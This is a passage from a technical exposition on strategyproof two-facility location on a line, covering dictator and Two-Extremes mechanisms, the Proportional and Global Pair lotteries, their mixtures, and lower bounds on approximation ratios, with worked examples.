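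The theorem also implies that n − 2 is the best possible ratio. Two-Extremes achieves it, so it is enough to show that a mechanism with a dictator cannot do better. Put the dictator at 0, n − 2 agents at ε and the last agent at 1, where ε is less than 1/n. With facilities at ε and 1, only the dictator walks, so OPT is ε. But the mechanism must build at 0, and the other facility has to go somewhere:

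- If it is between 0 and 2ε, the agent at 1 walks more than 1 − 2ε. This is more than (n − 2)ε, because nε is less than 1.
- If it is anywhere else, it is no closer to ε than the dictator's facility is. The n − 2 agents at ε then walk ε each, which adds up to (n − 2)ε.

In both cases the social cost is at least n − 2 times OPT. The theorem guarantees a facility at 0, so all n − 2 agents can be placed together beside it, and the proof doesn't need two equal groups.

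### Two neighbours and an isolated agent

The proof of the theorem begins with three agents, with agent 1 at 0, agent 2 at 100 and agent 3 at 101. The optimal total distance is 1, so a mechanism with a ratio of at most 4 has to put one facility near agent 1 and the other near agents 2 and 3. This second facility must lie between agents 2 and 3. If it were at 102, for example, agent 2 would walk 2. By reporting 101, she could leave only two reported positions, 0 and 101. The mechanism would then have to build at 101, and she would walk only 1.

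As long as agent 1 stays at 0 and the other two agents stay close to each other, the mechanism is in effect placing one facility for two agents, so it places that facility at the median of their two reports and a threshold p, which works like a phantom. The threshold may depend on which agent is isolated and where she is. It may also depend on which of the two neighbours is farther out, but Fotakis and Tzamos show that it is infinite for at least one of the two orders, which gives one neighbour an advantage over the other. The table shows the case where the threshold is 100 and agent 2 is the preferred neighbour.

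| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Their facility |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 99 | 98 | 99 |
| 99 | 101 | 100 |
| 101 | 102 | 101 |
| 102 | 101 | 102 |

If both agents are to the left of 100, the facility goes to whichever is farther out. If both are to the right of 100, it always goes to agent 2.

### Why the threshold must be extreme

The next step shows that the threshold is either infinite or at the isolated agent's position. If it is infinite, the facility always goes to the outer neighbour; otherwise, the facility always goes to the preferred one.

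Suppose instead that when agent 1 is at 0, the threshold is 10 and agent 2 is preferred. Four profiles then lead to a contradiction. The ratio is again at most 4.

| Profile | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Facilities the mechanism must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 10.2 | one at 10 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 10.2 | one at 10 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 100 | one at 10 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 100 | one at 0 and one at 9 |

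In profile A, the threshold lies between the two neighbours, so the facility goes at the threshold. Moving agent 1 to 10 gives profile B, which still has a facility at 10.

In profile B, agents 1 and 3 are the close pair and agent 2 is isolated. The pair's facility is at agent 1, the inner of the two. An inner agent gets the facility only if she is the preferred one and has reached the threshold, so agent 1 is preferred when agent 2 is isolated at 9.

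Agent 1 must then keep her facility when agent 3 moves away to 100. If she lost it, her position would lie in a gap of her option set. If she then moved to just left of the gap's right end, r, she would get a facility at r. If agent 3 moved to r as well, that facility would stay, and agent 1 would also get one because she is still preferred. Both facilities would then be beside agents 1 and 3, and agent 2 would have none.

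In profile C, agent 3 is the isolated agent, and agent 1 is again the inner neighbour with the facility. Agent 1 is therefore also preferred from the right, and she still gets a facility when she returns to 0.

Agent 2 must get a facility at 9 in profile D as well. With agent 1 at 0, agent 2 gets a facility at every position from 10 outwards, so any gap around 9 would end at 10 or sooner. If she stood just inside the gap's right end, the right-hand facility would be at 10 or further left. Agent 3 would then walk at least 90, while OPT would be less than 10.

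So the mechanism builds at 0 and 9 in profile D, and agent 3 walks 91. The optimal cost is 9, so the ratio is about 10, which contradicts the assumption that it is at most 4.

Similar comparisons show that the type of threshold depends only on who the agents are, not on where they stand. If every threshold is infinite, the mechanism is Two-Extremes. Otherwise there is a partial dictator, an agent who gets a facility in at least five of the six left-to-right orders of the three agents.

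### A three-agent mechanism that escapes the theorem

An agent can be a partial dictator without being a full dictator. Fotakis and Tzamos give a mechanism for three agents that uses Two-Extremes if agent 1 reports a position to the left of agent 3's. Otherwise it uses the one-dictator mechanism with agent 2 as the dictator. Agent 2 is guaranteed a facility in every left-to-right order except 1, 2, 3, so the mechanism is neither Two-Extremes nor dictatorial.

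Agents 1 and 3 can switch the mechanism from one rule to the other, but neither gains by doing so. For example, suppose agent 3 is at 0, agent 2 at 4 and agent 1 at 10. The one-dictator mechanism builds facilities at 4 and 12, so agent 3 travels a distance of 4. If she instead reports 11, the mechanism switches to Two-Extremes and builds at 4 and 11, so she still travels 4.

A planner has no reason to use this mechanism, since its ratio is 2 and Two-Extremes is optimal for three agents. But it is a counterexample to the theorem for three agents. The theorem doesn't cover four agents, although Fotakis and Tzamos knew of no nice mechanisms for that case other than Two-Extremes and the one-dictator mechanism.

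### From three agents to any number

Partial group strategyproofness extends the three-agent argument to three crowds, each at a single position. However, agents can switch crowds one at a time when there are more of them, which rules out partial dictators.

Suppose agent A is in the middle and has a facility, with B on her left and C and D on her right. C moves to the left, then B to the right, then D to the left. B has now swapped sides with C and D, and neither side was ever empty. With only two agents besides A, one on each side, this swap would be impossible because the first to move would leave her side empty.

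A keeps her facility throughout. If A were just to the right of the left-hand crowd and lost her facility when one of its members moved, the mechanism would build at the two extremes. That member could then have stayed on the left, falsely reported the position on the right, and had a facility where she lives, which strategyproofness rules out.

The same technique shows that if some crowd always gets a facility, one of its members always gets one. Otherwise, two separate pairs would each always get a facility. With one pair at 1, the other at 1.001 and a fifth agent at 0, the fifth agent would travel 1 while OPT is 0.002, and the ratio would grow without limit as the pairs moved closer together. This step requires at least five agents.

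The last step extends the result from three positions to every profile. Suppose the mechanism has no dictator but builds at some point a strictly between the leftmost and the rightmost agent. If all the other agents move to a, one by one, the facility stays at a. This gives a three-position profile in which the facilities are not at the two extremes, which the previous step ruled out. Fotakis and Tzamos use similar arguments for sites outside the extremes and for a dictator who is left without a facility.

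### Where the second facility can go

If there is a dictator, the theorem determines the location of only one of the two facilities. In *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*, Lu and colleagues prove that with five or more agents, the other facility is always at or beyond one of the two outermost reports, or at the dictator's position.

Suppose the second facility were strictly between the dictator and the rightmost agent. If all the agents except the dictator and those at the right end move to the second facility, it stays where it is, so this middle group has a facility. If the dictator and the middle group then trade places, the dictator is in the middle and has a facility. This contradicts the result for three positions, which allows only one of the three groups to have a facility when it is in the middle.

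A village between two isolated houses can therefore have a library of its own only if the dictator lives there.

The result also shows why a mechanism with a dictator and a bounded ratio cannot be continuous. Suppose the other agents are at 0 and 1, with at least one at each point, and the dictator moves from 0 to 1. OPT is zero when she is at either end, so the second facility has to be at 1 when she is at 0, and at 0 when she is at 1. While she is strictly between them, the second facility can only be at 1 or to its right, at 0 or to its left, or at her position. These three possibilities are separate, so the facility has to jump to get from one to another. It could stay at 1 until she arrives there, but at that point it has to be at 0. Two-Extremes is therefore the only continuous nice mechanism for five or more agents.

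Lu and colleagues call a position of the dictator where the second facility changes sides a switching point. In the one-dictator mechanism, it is halfway between the outermost agents. They found three new classes of nice mechanisms, described here with the outermost agents at 0 and 1:

- The switching point can be any number a between 0 and 1. If it is 1/5, for example, the second facility can jump from 1.8 to −0.2 when the dictator reaches 0.2. That mechanism's ratio is at most 4(n − 1).
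- There can be any number of switching points. While the dictator is between ε and 1 − ε, the second facility goes so far away on either side that nobody uses it. The ratio is at most (1/ε − 1)(n − 1).
- The switching point can depend on how many agents are on each side of the dictator. Each agent on her left moves it a little to the left, which makes it more likely that the second facility goes there. An agent on the left has nothing to gain by claiming to be on the right.

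None of these mechanisms has a better guarantee than the one-dictator mechanism, but they show that the family is large. Lu and colleagues leave open which conditions describe exactly the nice mechanisms with a dictator.

This result also limits what a planner can gain from a forecast of the agents' locations. Put one agent at 0, five at 0.01, five at 0.99 and one at 1. OPT is 0.02, with facilities at 0.01 and 0.99. A nice mechanism must put a facility at or beyond one of the ends, or both facilities at the same point, so its social cost is at least 0.06. The planner could choose a mechanism to suit a perfect forecast, but any mechanism whose ratio stays bounded when the forecast is wrong has a ratio of at least 3 here, and at least n/4 on similar profiles with n agents.

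### Three facilities, and streets that meet

Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no anonymous nice mechanism exists for three or more facilities if there are more agents than facilities. Suppose three facilities serve agents at 0, 10, 310 and 311, and the mechanism has a ratio below 10. The last two agents must then share a facility, which we can assume is at 311, so the agent at 310 is in a gap of her option set. This gap cannot extend as far left as 110. If it did and she were at 210 instead, she would be at least 100 from every facility, although OPT would be only 10, with the agents at 0 and 10 sharing a facility.

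If she is just to the right of the gap's left end, she gets a facility at that end. When the last agent moves there, the mechanism must also build at her position, because it favours the outer agent of a close pair. Two facilities then serve the close pair, and the agents at 0 and 10 share the third. The social cost is at least 10, while OPT is close to zero. With two facilities, the gap can reach all the way to the isolated agent, so this argument does not rule out Two-Extremes.

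Fotakis and Tzamos left open whether mechanisms that are not anonymous can do better with three or more facilities.

With three facilities, no rule with a bounded ratio is continuous, even if it is not strategyproof. Put two agents at 0 and two at 1. If one of the agents at 0 moves to 0.01, a bounded ratio requires facilities at 0, 0.01 and 1. If one of the agents at 1 moves to 0.99 instead, the facilities must be at 0, 0.99 and 1. The two profiles are almost the same, but the middle facility is near 0 in one and near 1 in the other. Pareto efficiency requires the same placements. Ehlers (2001), in *Independence Axioms for the Provision of Multiple Public Goods as Options*, proves the related result that efficiency is incompatible with a property called interval continuity when there are three or more facilities. With two facilities, Two-Extremes has both properties.

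On a star, where three streets meet at a point, a strategyproof mechanism can always find the best placement for one facility, as it can on any network without loops. For two facilities, Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a bounded approximation ratio, even with three agents and even if a dictator is allowed.

Any two of the three streets, A, B and C, form a line, and each line can have at most one partial dictator. We can number the agents so that agent 1 is the partial dictator on the line formed by A and B, if there is one, and agent 2 is not the partial dictator on the line formed by A and C. Suppose agent 1 is far out on A, agent 2 is a short way up B and agent 3 is a short way up C. Agents 2 and 3 then have to share a facility somewhere between them. If it is on B or at the junction, the mechanism still gives agent 2 a facility at her location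 when she moves to the junction. This is a contradiction, because she is then the middle agent on the line formed by A and C but not its partial dictator. If the facility is on C, moving agent 3 to the junction leads to the same contradiction on the line formed by A and B.

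## Choosing the two sites by lottery

With n ≥ 5 agents, a deterministic strategyproof rule for two facilities on a line has a ratio of at least n − 2, and on a star its ratio is unbounded. Drawing the sites at random can give a much lower ratio. In 2010, Lu and colleagues found a lottery whose expected social cost is at most four times OPT for any number of agents. It works on a line, on a star and in any other space where distances obey the triangle inequality. The best previously known lottery had a ratio of n/2 and worked only on a line.

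### Strategyproofness in expectation

The simplest way to make a lottery strategyproof is to draw one of several strategyproof rules at random and apply it. For example, the planner might choose a dictator by lot. Such a lottery is universally strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, even if she learns the result of the draw before she reports. One lottery of this kind in *Heterogeneous Facility Location Games* (2020) flips a coin to decide which end of the street gets both facilities.

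However, a lottery between Two-Extremes and the one-dictator mechanism doesn't remove their worst cases. On the earlier profile with one agent at −1, 50 at 0 and 49 at 1, both mechanisms have a cost of 50 times OPT, whoever the dictator is, so any lottery over them does too.

Lu and colleagues ask for less. A lottery f is strategyproof in expectation if no false report lowers an agent's expected distance to the nearer facility:

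E[ cost( f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ ) ] ≤ E[ cost( f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ ) ]

for every agent i, every location profile x and every false position xᵢ′. As Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Anchoring for Truthfulness*, explain, a lie may help in some draws and hurt in others, but it can't help on average. Every universally strategyproof lottery has this property, but the converse is false.

The definition assumes that agents care only about expected distance. A resident must be indifferent between walking 2 kilometres for certain and an even chance of walking 4 kilometres or nothing. She must also trust the planner to use the announced odds, since she can't check them from a single draw.

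In some related problems, the stronger requirement does little harm. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies a planner who must choose from a given list of sites. The best deterministic strategyproof rule in this setting has a ratio of 2n − 1, and the best universally strategyproof lottery has a ratio of 4.

### The Proportional mechanism

The lottery that Lu and colleagues found is the Proportional mechanism, and it draws two agents and builds at their reports:

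- It draws the first agent, the anchor, uniformly from all n agents.
- It draws the second agent with probability proportional to her distance from the anchor.

If everyone reports the same position, both facilities go there.

Suppose three agents are at 0, 1 and 10. OPT is 1, for example with facilities at 0 and 10. If the Proportional mechanism builds at 0 and 1, the total distance is 9, because the agent at 10 has to walk 9. If it builds at either of the other two pairs, the total distance is 1.

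| Anchor | Second agent, with probability | Expected social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1/11) or 10 (10/11) | 19/11 ≈ 1.73 |
| 1 | 0 (1/10) or 10 (9/10) | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0 (10/19) or 1 (9/19) | 1 |

Each anchor has probability 1/3, so the expected social cost is about 1.51.

Two-Extremes is optimal for three agents, so a planner should still use it there. The lottery becomes useful with more agents. For example, with one agent at −1, 50 at 0 and 49 at 1, the lottery has an expected cost of about 2.9, compared with 50 for Two-Extremes.

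Because the second draw weights agents by their distance from the anchor, agents at the anchor's position cannot be chosen second. So if everyone lives at one of two points, the mechanism always builds at both, as a bounded ratio requires.

### Why no lie helps

Reports have no influence on who becomes the anchor, so it is enough to show that lying doesn't help an agent for any given anchor. If she is the anchor herself, honesty gives her a facility at her door. Otherwise, let

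- d be the distance from the anchor to her true position, and d′ the distance from the anchor to her false report
- c be her expected distance if she is honest
- T be the sum of all agents' distances from the anchor if she is honest
- m be the distance she walks if the second draw picks her false report.

If she lies, the sum of the distances becomes T + d′ − d. Her expected distance changes by

[ d′ · m − c · (d′ − d) ] / (T + d′ − d).

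The term d′ · m is her loss from lying, because the second facility may now go to a place where she doesn't live. The term c · (d′ − d) is her gain, because claiming to live farther from the anchor makes the second draw less likely to pick someone else.

The price is always at least as large as the benefit. If d′ is at most d, there is no benefit. If d′ is larger, note that c is at most d, because she can always use the anchor's facility. If she lies and the draw picks her, she walks either to the anchor or to her false report:

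- If she walks to the anchor, m is d. The price is d′ · d, and the benefit is smaller because c is at most d and d′ − d is less than d′.
- If she walks to her false report, m is the distance between the truth and the lie. By the triangle inequality, this is at least d′ − d. The price is again at least the benefit, because d′ is larger than c.

For example, suppose a large crowd lives at 0, one agent at 1 and another at 10, and the anchor comes from the crowd. If the agent at 1 reports her true location, the draw picks her with probability 1/11, and her expected distance is 10/11, or about 0.909. If she reports 1.3, her chance of being picked rises from 9.1 to 11.5 per cent, but a facility placed at her reported location would be 0.3 away from her. Her expected distance rises to about 0.919.

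This example also shows that whether lying helps her depends on the assumption about expected distance. Suppose instead that she wants to minimise the expected square of the distance, so that a walk twice as long is four times as bad for her. The same lie lowers that from 0.909 to about 0.895, and she should report 1.3. Short walks hardly bother her, so she will accept a facility a short distance away in return for a smaller chance of a long walk.

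Lu and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to lie even after she sees who the anchor is. But she may have a reason if she can foresee the second draw, so the Proportional mechanism is not universally strategyproof, as the following argument shows.

Suppose two agents are at 0 and 10, a third is between them, and a deterministic strategyproof rule always builds at two of the three reports. If the rule builds at the third agent's report when she is at 4, it must also do so whenever she is between 2 and 7. Otherwise she would gain by reporting 4, which is closer to her than 0 or 10. Repeating this argument from other points extends the result to every position between 0 and 10. Each such rule therefore builds at her report either everywhere between the other two agents or nowhere, so a lottery over such rules gives her the same chance of a facility at every position. Under the Proportional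 mechanism, her chance is about 52 per cent at 1 and 56 per cent at 5, so it is not such a lottery.

Lu and colleagues note that the mechanism isn't group strategyproof either. Suppose 1,000 agents live at 0 and three others live at 1, 2 and 10. The anchor is almost always at 0, and the agents at 1 and 2 then have expected distances of about 0.923 and 1.615. If they both report 1.65, these fall to about 0.913 and 1.591, because their matching reports make the compromise site more likely to be drawn. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any group strategyproof lottery has a ratio that doesn't grow with n.

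### Why the ratio is 4

The best placement divides the agents into a left group, whose members walk a total of OPT_L, and a right group, whose members walk a total of OPT_R. Suppose the anchor is in the left group. The proof by Lu and colleagues bounds three walking distances, averaged over the possible anchors in that group.

1. The left group can use the anchor's facility. The distance between two members is at most the sum of their distances to the group's best site, and it follows that the group's average total walk is at most 2 · OPT_L.
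2. The second draw may also land in the left group, and the right group then has no facility of its own. Let U be the total distance from the anchor to the left group and V the total distance to the right group. This happens with probability U / (U + V), and it makes the right group walk at most V. The expected cost is at most U, which averages at most 2 · OPT_L.
3. If the second draw lands in the right group, one of its members has a facility at her position. The draw favours members who live farther from the anchor, so the group may do worse than with a random member's position. Lu and colleagues show that its expected walk is at most 4 · OPT_R.

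The total is at most 4 · OPT_L + 4 · OPT_R = 4 · OPT. By symmetry, the same bound holds if the anchor is in the right group.

Step 2 is the reason for drawing with probability proportional to distance. The farther away the right group is, the farther its agents must travel if it gets no facility, but the less likely it is to get none. The two effects cancel, so the bound doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are.

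The ratio of 4 is exact. It appears when there is a large crowd, one agent just beside it and one far away. Suppose 100 residents live at 0, one lives 10 centimetres from them and one lives a kilometre away. OPT is 10 centimetres, with facilities at 0 and at the distant resident's home. The expected cost under the Proportional mechanism is about 39 centimetres, and nearly all of it comes from two cases:

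- The anchor is in the crowd, with a probability of 98 per cent. The second facility almost always goes to the distant resident, and the neighbour walks 10 centimetres. With a probability of about 1 in 10,000 it goes to the neighbour, and the distant resident walks a kilometre, which adds another 10 centimetres on average. This case contributes about 20 centimetres.
- The anchor is the neighbour, with a probability of 1 in 102. If the second facility goes to the distant resident, the crowd of 100 walks 10 metres in total. With a probability of about 1 per cent it goes to the crowd instead, and the distant resident's walk adds another 10 metres on average. This case also contributes about 20 centimetres.

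The ratio approaches 4 as the crowd grows and the neighbour moves closer to it. The mechanism produces the best placement for these 102 residents in about 99 draws out of 100. About half of the expected cost comes from the roughly 1 in 5,000 chance that the distant resident has to walk a kilometre. The guarantee applies to the average over draws, so a single draw can be much worse.

If the neighbour lives 10 centimetres on the other side of the crowd, the expected cost hardly changes. But Two-Extremes would then build at the neighbour's home instead of the crowd's, and the crowd would walk 10 metres in total, which is 100 times OPT.

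### The Global Pair mechanism

For 16 years, no published strategyproof rule had a ratio below 4. In August 2026, Ma and Peng used a second lottery to get below 4 in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. Their Global Pair mechanism draws both agents at once, choosing each pair with probability proportional to the distance between its members.

For agents at 0, 1 and 10, the pairwise distances are 1, 9 and 10, which add up to 20. The mechanism builds at 0 and 1 with probability 1/20, and the social cost is then 9. With either other pair of sites, it is 1. The expected social cost is 28/20 = 1.4, compared with 1.51 for the Proportional mechanism.

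Ma and Peng show that Global Pair can also be carried out in two draws. The first picks the anchor, with each agent's chance proportional to her total distance from all the others. The second is the same as in the Proportional mechanism. In the example, the total distances are 11, 10 and 19, so the agent at 10 is the anchor with a probability of 47.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent under the Proportional mechanism.

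The effect is larger with the crowd of 100. The distant resident is now the anchor about half the time, which halves the neighbour's chance of being the anchor. The expected cost falls from 39 to about 30 centimetres.

*Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia 2026) gives another description of the same lottery on a line. The planner draws a gap between two neighbouring reports, with probability proportional to the length of the gap times the number of agents on its left times the number on its right. She then draws one agent uniformly from each side. With agents at 0, 1 and 10, the gap between 0 and 1 has weight 1 · 1 · 2 = 2 and the gap between 1 and 10 has weight 9 · 2 · 1 = 18. The best placement also splits the agents into two groups at a gap, but if the planner always uses the best gap, agents can gain by lying. Global Pair draws the gap at random instead.

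### Why Global Pair is strategyproof on a line

Under Global Pair, a false report also changes the odds of the first draw, so the proof can't fix the anchor. Let c again be the agent's expected distance if she is honest. For each other agent i, let uᵢ be the distance from i to her true position, uᵢ′ the distance from i to her false report, and mᵢ the distance she walks if the lottery picks her false report together with i. Lying doesn't help her if

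Σ uᵢ′ · mᵢ ≥ c · Σ (uᵢ′ − uᵢ),

where both sums run over all the other agents. Each term has the same form as the comparison for the Proportional mechanism, with agent i as the anchor.

If agent i lives at least c away from her, the inequality holds for that term alone, by the same argument as before. It can fail for closer neighbours. Suppose agent i lives at the same point as her. Then uᵢ and mᵢ are both zero, so the left term is zero while the right term is positive. If she claims to live elsewhere, her report and agent i's can be drawn together, which was impossible before, and that pair places a facility at her home.

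More distant agents have to make up for this shortfall. Ma and Peng compare the other agents three at a time and show that the surplus from the two farther ones covers the shortfall from the nearest, provided that distances obey Ptolemy's inequality:

d(p, s) · d(q, t) ≤ d(p, q) · d(s, t) + d(p, t) · d(q, s)

for any four points p, q, s and t. On a line, this always holds. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 in that order, both sides are 18.

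The inequality also holds in the plane and in higher-dimensional Euclidean space, but it fails on some road networks. Ma and Peng give an example with 14 agents, 11 of them at the same junction, in which one of the 11 lowers her expected distance from 2/13 to 9/59 by lying. The Proportional mechanism is strategyproof on every network.

### Profiles on which Global Pair does badly

Global Pair also has a ratio of exactly 4, but it approaches that ratio on different profiles. Suppose 100 agents live at 0, 100 live at 1 and one lives at 2. OPT is 1, with facilities at 0 and 1. The table shows what the lottery does on this profile.

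| Facilities | Number of pairs | Distance | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The lottery picks the agent at 2 with a probability of only 2.9 per cent, but when it does, 100 other agents each travel a distance of 1. The expected social cost is 40,000/10,300, or about 3.88, and it approaches 4 as the crowds grow. The Proportional mechanism's expected social cost on this profile is about 2.95.

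The Proportional mechanism does badly in towns where the walk under the best placement is tiny compared with the distance between the two sites in that placement, while Global Pair does badly where the walk is as long as that distance.

### Dispersion

To measure this difference, Ma and Peng use the dispersion of a location profile, the number h in the two guarantees given earlier. Take a best placement, let δ be the distance between its two facilities, and let cᵢ be agent i's distance to the nearer one. The dispersion is

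h = Σ cᵢ · min( cᵢ/δ , 1 ) / Σ cᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the agents' walks as fractions of δ, with each fraction capped at 1. Agents who walk farther have more weight, and those who don't walk have none. In the profile with the crowd and its neighbour, only the neighbour walks, and her 10 centimetres are 1/10,000 of the kilometre between the facilities, so h is 0.0001. In the profile with two crowds, only the agent at 2 walks, and her distance of 1 equals the distance between the facilities, so h is 1.

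The guarantees are (4 − h/2) · OPT for the Proportional mechanism and (3 + h) · OPT for Global Pair.

For Global Pair, Ma and Peng add up the expected walking distance by groups of three agents. When the lottery picks two members of a group, the third walks to the nearer one. If the distances within the group are α ≤ β ≤ γ, the three possible choices together contribute 2αβ + αγ, divided by the total distance over all pairs. For agents at 0, 1 and 10 this gives (18 + 10)/20, the same 1.4 as before. Ma and Peng then assign these contributions to the agents' walks in the best placement, with at most 3c + c · min(c/δ, 1) assigned to a walk of length c. Adding this up over all agents gives the bound (3 + h) · OPT.

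For the Proportional mechanism, Ma and Peng keep terms that Lu and colleagues dropped. Step 2 of the earlier proof replaces the expected cost, U · V / (U + V), with the upper bound U, and step 3 counts the right group's walk as if the second draw always landed in that group. Ma and Peng use the actual probabilities of where the second draw lands, and they also lower the bound in step 3 from 4 · OPT_R to 3 · OPT_R. Averaged over all anchors, the total is then at most (4 − h/2) · OPT.

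### Mixing the two lotteries

The planner can now combine the lotteries. She uses the Proportional mechanism with probability λ and Global Pair with probability 1 − λ, where λ is a number that she fixes before anyone reports. Honesty minimises an agent's expected distance under each lottery, so it also does so under the mixture. By the two bounds, the expected cost is at most

λ · (4 − h/2) + (1 − λ) · (3 + h) = 3 + λ + (1 − 3λ/2) · h

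times OPT. With λ = 2/3, the last term vanishes, and the mixture costs at most 11/3, or about 3.667, times OPT on every profile. She could roll a die and use the Proportional mechanism unless it shows a five or a six. This ratio is exact, because on the profile with the crowd and its neighbour the two lotteries approach 4 and 3, and the mixture approaches 4 · 2/3 + 3 · 1/3 = 11/3.

A different λ might do better, since the Proportional mechanism's bound of 4 − h/2 need not be exact when h is large. Ma and Peng showed that no λ gives a ratio below about 3.519, but left open what ratio the best λ achieves. Independently and at the same time, Jia settled this question for the line by proving that the Proportional mechanism's cost is at most (4 − κh) · OPT, where κ = 4√3 − 6 ≈ 0.928.

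The improvement uses the order of the agents on the line. Suppose the anchor is in the right group and lives to the right of that group's best site. If the second draw picks someone to her left in the same group, both facilities are in the right group, and everyone in the left group can walk to the closer one instead of the anchor's. Each of them saves the full distance between the two facilities. In the plane, the members of the other group might live in different directions, so the second facility need not be closer to all of them.

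For each λ, Jia shows that the exact ratio on the line is the larger of 3 + λ and 4 − κλ. The two are equal at λ = 1/(1 + κ), or about 0.519, and the ratio is then

(74 + 4√3)/23 ≈ 3.519.

This table shows the social cost, as a multiple of OPT, that each rule approaches on the two kinds of profile that determine this value. In the second row, the crowd at 0 is 1 + √3 (about 2.73) times as large as the crowd at 1, which is the worst ratio for the Proportional mechanism.

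| Profile | Proportional | Global Pair | λ = 2/3 | λ ≈ 0.519 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd, one agent just beside it, one far away | 4 | 3 | 3.667 | 3.519 |
| Crowds at 0 and 1, one agent at 2 | 3.072 | 4 | 3.381 | 3.519 |

With λ = 2/3, the planner uses the Proportional mechanism too often, and the first profile is the harder one. With Jia's λ, the two profiles are equally hard, and any change in λ would worsen the result on one of them. A planner needs something other than a fixed mixture of these two lotteries to get below 3.519 on the line.

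The result for λ = 2/3 also holds in the plane, where Jia's proof doesn't work. Both papers date from August 2026, and newer work may have lowered the ratio again. The ratio could still fall much further, since the lower bound that Ma and Peng prove for lotteries is only about 1.207.

With three facilities, no anonymous deterministic strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio, but some randomized rules do. Jia's Product-Gap rule draws three agents with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between them, and it has a ratio of 6. The Random-Anchor Volume rule draws one agent uniformly and the other two with probability proportional to the same product, and its ratio is at most 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered this second rule while working with Aziz and colleagues.

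## How much loss a lottery cannot avoid

The best known lottery has a ratio of about 3.519 on the line. To limit how much better another lottery could be, we need a proof that covers every strategyproof lottery, not just the known ones. On any single profile, some strategyproof rule achieves OPT, because a rule can ignore the reports and always choose the two sites that are best for that profile. The proof must therefore compare at least two profiles, using the fact that nobody may gain by a lie that changes one into the other.

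### Why the deterministic proof does not carry over

The proof that every deterministic rule loses in proportion to n relies on option sets. A crowd always gets the nearest site in its option set, so if the set has no gaps, the crowd gets a facility exactly where it lives. Under a lottery, a site can be in the option set and still be very unlikely to get a facility. For example, an agent's option set under the Proportional mechanism is the whole line, because whatever point she reports, she becomes the anchor with probability 1/n and that point gets a facility.

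The deterministic proof ends with an example in which two crowds are 10 centimetres apart and one agent is a kilometre away. In this example, the cost of a rule without gaps is 204 times OPT. The Proportional mechanism places its facilities at the two crowds in only about one draw in 200, and its expected cost is about twice OPT.

The lemma of Lu and colleagues that agents at the same location cannot gain by lying together compares only distances, so it also holds for expected distances. The next step of the proof fails for lotteries. If a deterministic rule builds at z and an agent changes her report to z, the facility stays there. If a lottery builds at z with a probability of 30 per cent and she changes her report to z, strategyproofness guarantees only that the expected distance from z does not rise. Different lotteries can have the same expected distance. For example, an expected distance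 of 500 metres can mean that the nearest facility is certain to be 500 metres away, or that it is equally likely to be at z or a kilometre away. The lottery may therefore build at z less often and near z more often after she changes her report.

For universally strategyproof lotteries, averaging over the rules in the draw can replace this step. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* does this for a planner who must choose from a list of sites on a line. Each rule in the draw has a ratio of nearly 7 or more on at least one of four profiles, and at least 1 on the other three, so its four ratios add up to nearly 10 or more. The lottery's four expected ratios therefore also add up to nearly 10 or more, and at least one of them is nearly 5/2 or more. This method does not cover the Proportional mechanism, which is not universally strategyproof.

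### Moving one isolated agent

Lu and colleagues proved the first lower bound for all strategyproof lotteries, about 1.045, in *Tighter Bounds for Facility Games* (2009). They started from the profile used to prove the 3/2 bound for deterministic rules, which has one agent at −1, one at 1 and the other n − 2 at 0. The version of their argument below omits terms that vanish as n grows.

Two facilities cannot be at all three of the points −1, 0 and 1, so the expected distances from these points to the nearest facility add up to at least 1. The crowd at 0 is large, so a lottery with a ratio of at most 2 must keep the crowd's expected distance close to zero. One of the lone agents, say the one at 1, therefore has an expected distance of at least about 1/2.

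Suppose she lives at 1 + t instead, with t below 1/2. The expected distance from 1 to the nearest facility must still be at least 1/2, or an agent at 1 would gain by reporting 1 + t, so the expected distance from 1 + t is at least 1/2 − t. OPT is still 1. Let P be the probability that the facility nearest to her is the one at 0.

- With probability 1 − P, her nearest facility is somewhere else. The agents at −1 and 0 then walk at least 1 in total. Adding her own expected distance gives a social cost of at least (1 − P) + (1/2 − t).
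- With probability P, she walks 1 + t to the facility at 0. The social cost is therefore at least (1 − P) + P · (1 + t), which equals 1 + tP.

As P rises, the bound from the first case falls and the bound from the second case rises. Lu and colleagues move the agent to about 1.146, and the two bounds then meet at 1.045, when P is about 0.31.

The loss is small because the proof constrains only one agent's distance, and each metre she moves shortens the distance she provably has to walk by a metre. She therefore can't move far, and the best placement hardly changes.

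### A lie that affects a whole crowd

In August 2026, Ma and Peng raised the lower bound from 1.045 to (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. Their construction places other agents at the true position of the agent who might lie, so whatever the lottery does to keep her honest hurts them.

The proof uses two profiles, with k smaller than m:

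- In profile A, m agents are at 0, k agents are at 1/2 and m agents are at 1.
- Profile B is the same, except that one of the k agents in the middle reports −m.

If m is 100, k is 59 and distances are in kilometres, profile A has two villages of 100 people each, one kilometre apart, with a hamlet of 59 people halfway between them. In profile B, one person from the hamlet claims to live 100 kilometres away.

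| Profile | Best sites | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | k/2 = 29.5 |
| B | −100 and 1/2 | m = 100 |

In profile A, the best choice is to have the hamlet's residents walk. In profile B, the distant agent would have to travel 100 kilometres without a facility near her, so one facility goes to her. The other goes to the hamlet, and the 200 villagers walk half a kilometre each. A planner who always chose the best sites would reward the lie, since it brings a facility to where the liar lives.

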